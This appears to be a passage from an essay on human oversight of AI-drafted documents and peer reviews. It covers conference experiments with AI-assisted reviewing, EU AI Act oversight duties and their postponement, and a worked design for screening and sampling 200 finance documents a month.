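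NeurIPS is now testing different kinds of AI help for reviewers. Volunteers review some papers unaided, some with open-ended access to a model and some with a more structured version. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing what help, if any, the reviewer had. NeurIPS provides the model and logs every exchange, so researchers can see whether a reviewer asked for an explanation or a verdict. A company could use similar logs to check that the credit manager wrote the first note before consulting the model, although the logs would not show whether the manager had used a private account.

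### Time, outside evidence and named checks

A manager who has 12 minutes for an hour's work will probably cut corners under any rule. In ICML's survey, the most common advice to conferences was to give reviewers fewer papers, better matched to their expertise. Conferences can also reduce the number of submissions. ICML may reject papers by authors who divide one piece of research into many small submissions, and it requires anyone who submits four or more papers to help run the review process. It also gives the best quarter of its reviewers free registration. A company can go further by deciding that some documents don't need a person's approval.

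Organisations can run some checks without an AI model. Software tests can show whether code works, and a simple program can add the short-term and long-term debt in a supplier's accounts and compare the total with the figure in the report. The program may have bugs, but it is unlikely to make the same errors as the model. These checks cover only what someone has specified, so a person still has to consider, for example, whether the supplier's biggest customer is about to leave.

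If a reviewer has to use a model, one from another developer is a reasonable starting point. But leading models share many errors, so the organisation should test the reviewer's model on mistakes the producing model has made.

Making a reviewer responsible for an approval is more useful when the approval form asks for evidence. A signature alone identifies someone to blame after a failure but doesn't make the failure less likely, as *Mata v. Avianca* showed. Instead of ticking "approved", the credit manager could enter the page of the accounts that gives the total debt. A model could supply the page number too, but a colleague could check it in a minute.

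An organisation can also pay reviewers for the seeded errors they find. Otherwise, as Yin and colleagues showed, it might need to offer very large bonuses.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known legal rule on human oversight of AI, covers high-risk systems. These include many that are used to sort job applications or assess a person's creditworthiness. The article could apply to a bank's assessment of a person applying for a loan, but it normally wouldn't apply to a report on a supplier company.

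Article 14 mostly requires the company that provides the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. In proportion to the risk, the company must enable those people to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

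These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies that law as Regulation 2026/1744. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products will follow in 2028.

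It is unclear whether an overseer who delegates to another model would satisfy the Act. Suppose a loan officer must review a system's recommendation to refuse an applicant, and asks a chatbot whether the recommendation looks right. The system's provider may have met Article 14 in full, because the officer could have understood and overridden the recommendation. The bank has also assigned a competent person to oversee the system, at least on paper. But if the bank knows that its officers routinely pass the decision to a chatbot, a regulator could argue that no competent person is actually overseeing the system.

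The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. With some exceptions for law enforcement and border control, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. If both asked the same model, it would be hard to argue that they had verified the match separately. Courts have not yet settled this because the duties are not in force.

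### Whether AI reviewing is necessary

Some researchers argue that peer review can't survive without AI. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a discussion paper in the journal *Management Science*, treats peer review as an operation that is strained when submissions outgrow reviewing capacity. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and submissions to CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, more than doubled. If conferences have to choose between rushed human reviews and careful AI reviews, the AI reviews may serve authors better. The paper acknowledges that finding a good way to combine people and AI will take substantial experimentation.

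Reviewing capacity can grow with submissions, because every paper has authors who can review. In 2026, ICML's 17,310 main-track reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews of 23,918 papers, or about 5.2 reviews each. If submissions doubled and each new paper brought in as many reviewers as before, that average would stay the same. But the additional reviewers may be less experienced, and a good reviewer needs expertise as well as time.

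A shortage of reviewers also doesn't justify secret delegation. If AI reviews are good enough, a conference can produce them more cheaply and consistently than thousands of reviewers using their own chatbots. AAAI's reviews would have cost less than $23,000 in total, though OpenAI donated the computing credits. The conference could then use its reviewers' limited time where AI is weakest. The shortage is therefore a much better argument for labelled AI reviews, or for fewer human reviews per paper, than for reviewers signing a model's opinion as their own.

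### A worked design for 200 documents a month

Suppose a finance team has 40 reviewer hours a month to approve 200 AI-drafted documents. Checking a document properly against its sources takes an hour. If the team divides its time equally, each document gets 12 minutes, which encourages reviewers to delegate the check to AI.

The team could instead start by screening all 200 documents openly. A program compares the figures with the accounts. A model from a different developer than the producer's receives the source documents and lists possible faults. The reviewers then divide their time as follows.

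| Work | Documents | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full review where a mistake would cost most | 20 | 20 |
| Check of specific warnings from the screening, 20 minutes each | 30 | 10 |
| Full review of a random sample without warnings | 6 | 6 |
| Full review of extra documents with seeded errors | 4 | 4 |
| Release after screening alone | 144 | 0 |

In the full reviews, reviewers write down their own judgement and the source page for each important figure before they see the screening results. Someone outside the team plants errors in some documents and makes sure that nobody relies on those documents.

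To illustrate the trade-offs with invented numbers, suppose one document in ten has a serious fault, including 2 of the 20 most important documents. A full review catches 80 percent of faults and a 12-minute review catches 30 percent. The screening flags half of the faulty documents, and reviewers confirm every real fault it flags.

| Approach | Faulty documents that pass, out of 20 | Important ones that pass, out of 2 |
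|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes for every document | 14 | 1.4 |
| Secret delegation of every document to a model as good as the screening | 10 | 1 |
| The design above | about 9 | 0.4 |

The design lets through almost as many faulty documents as secret delegation and takes far more hours. Its main advantages are that it catches more of the costly faults, keeps an honest record and lets the team measure what it misses. But if the screening flagged fewer than about 22 percent of the faulty documents, the team would let through more faults overall than with 12-minute reviews, though still fewer of the costly ones.

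Delegation would do the most damage in the random sample. If reviewers gave those six documents to the screening model, it would probably pass them again, and the team would conclude that the screening missed almost nothing. The team leader should therefore ask reviewers to explain some of these documents in person.

Even an honest sample takes time to become useful. About 6 percent of the documents without warnings would be faulty, so in three months out of four the reviewers would find no fault in the sample. Over a year they would read 72 documents and find three or four faults, enough for a rough estimate of what the screening misses. With 48 seeded documents a year, the organisation could estimate the team's own miss rate to within about 11 percentage points, but not precisely enough to judge individual reviewers. The seeded documents would also raise the share of faulty documents in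 the full reviews from about 9 to 21 percent, which should help reviewers stay alert.

The largest drawback is that 144 documents a month go out without a person reading them. The log should record these as "screened, not read", and anyone who relies on these documents should know what that means. If a law or contract requires a person to review every document properly, the team needs 200 hours a month or must limit itself to 40 documents.
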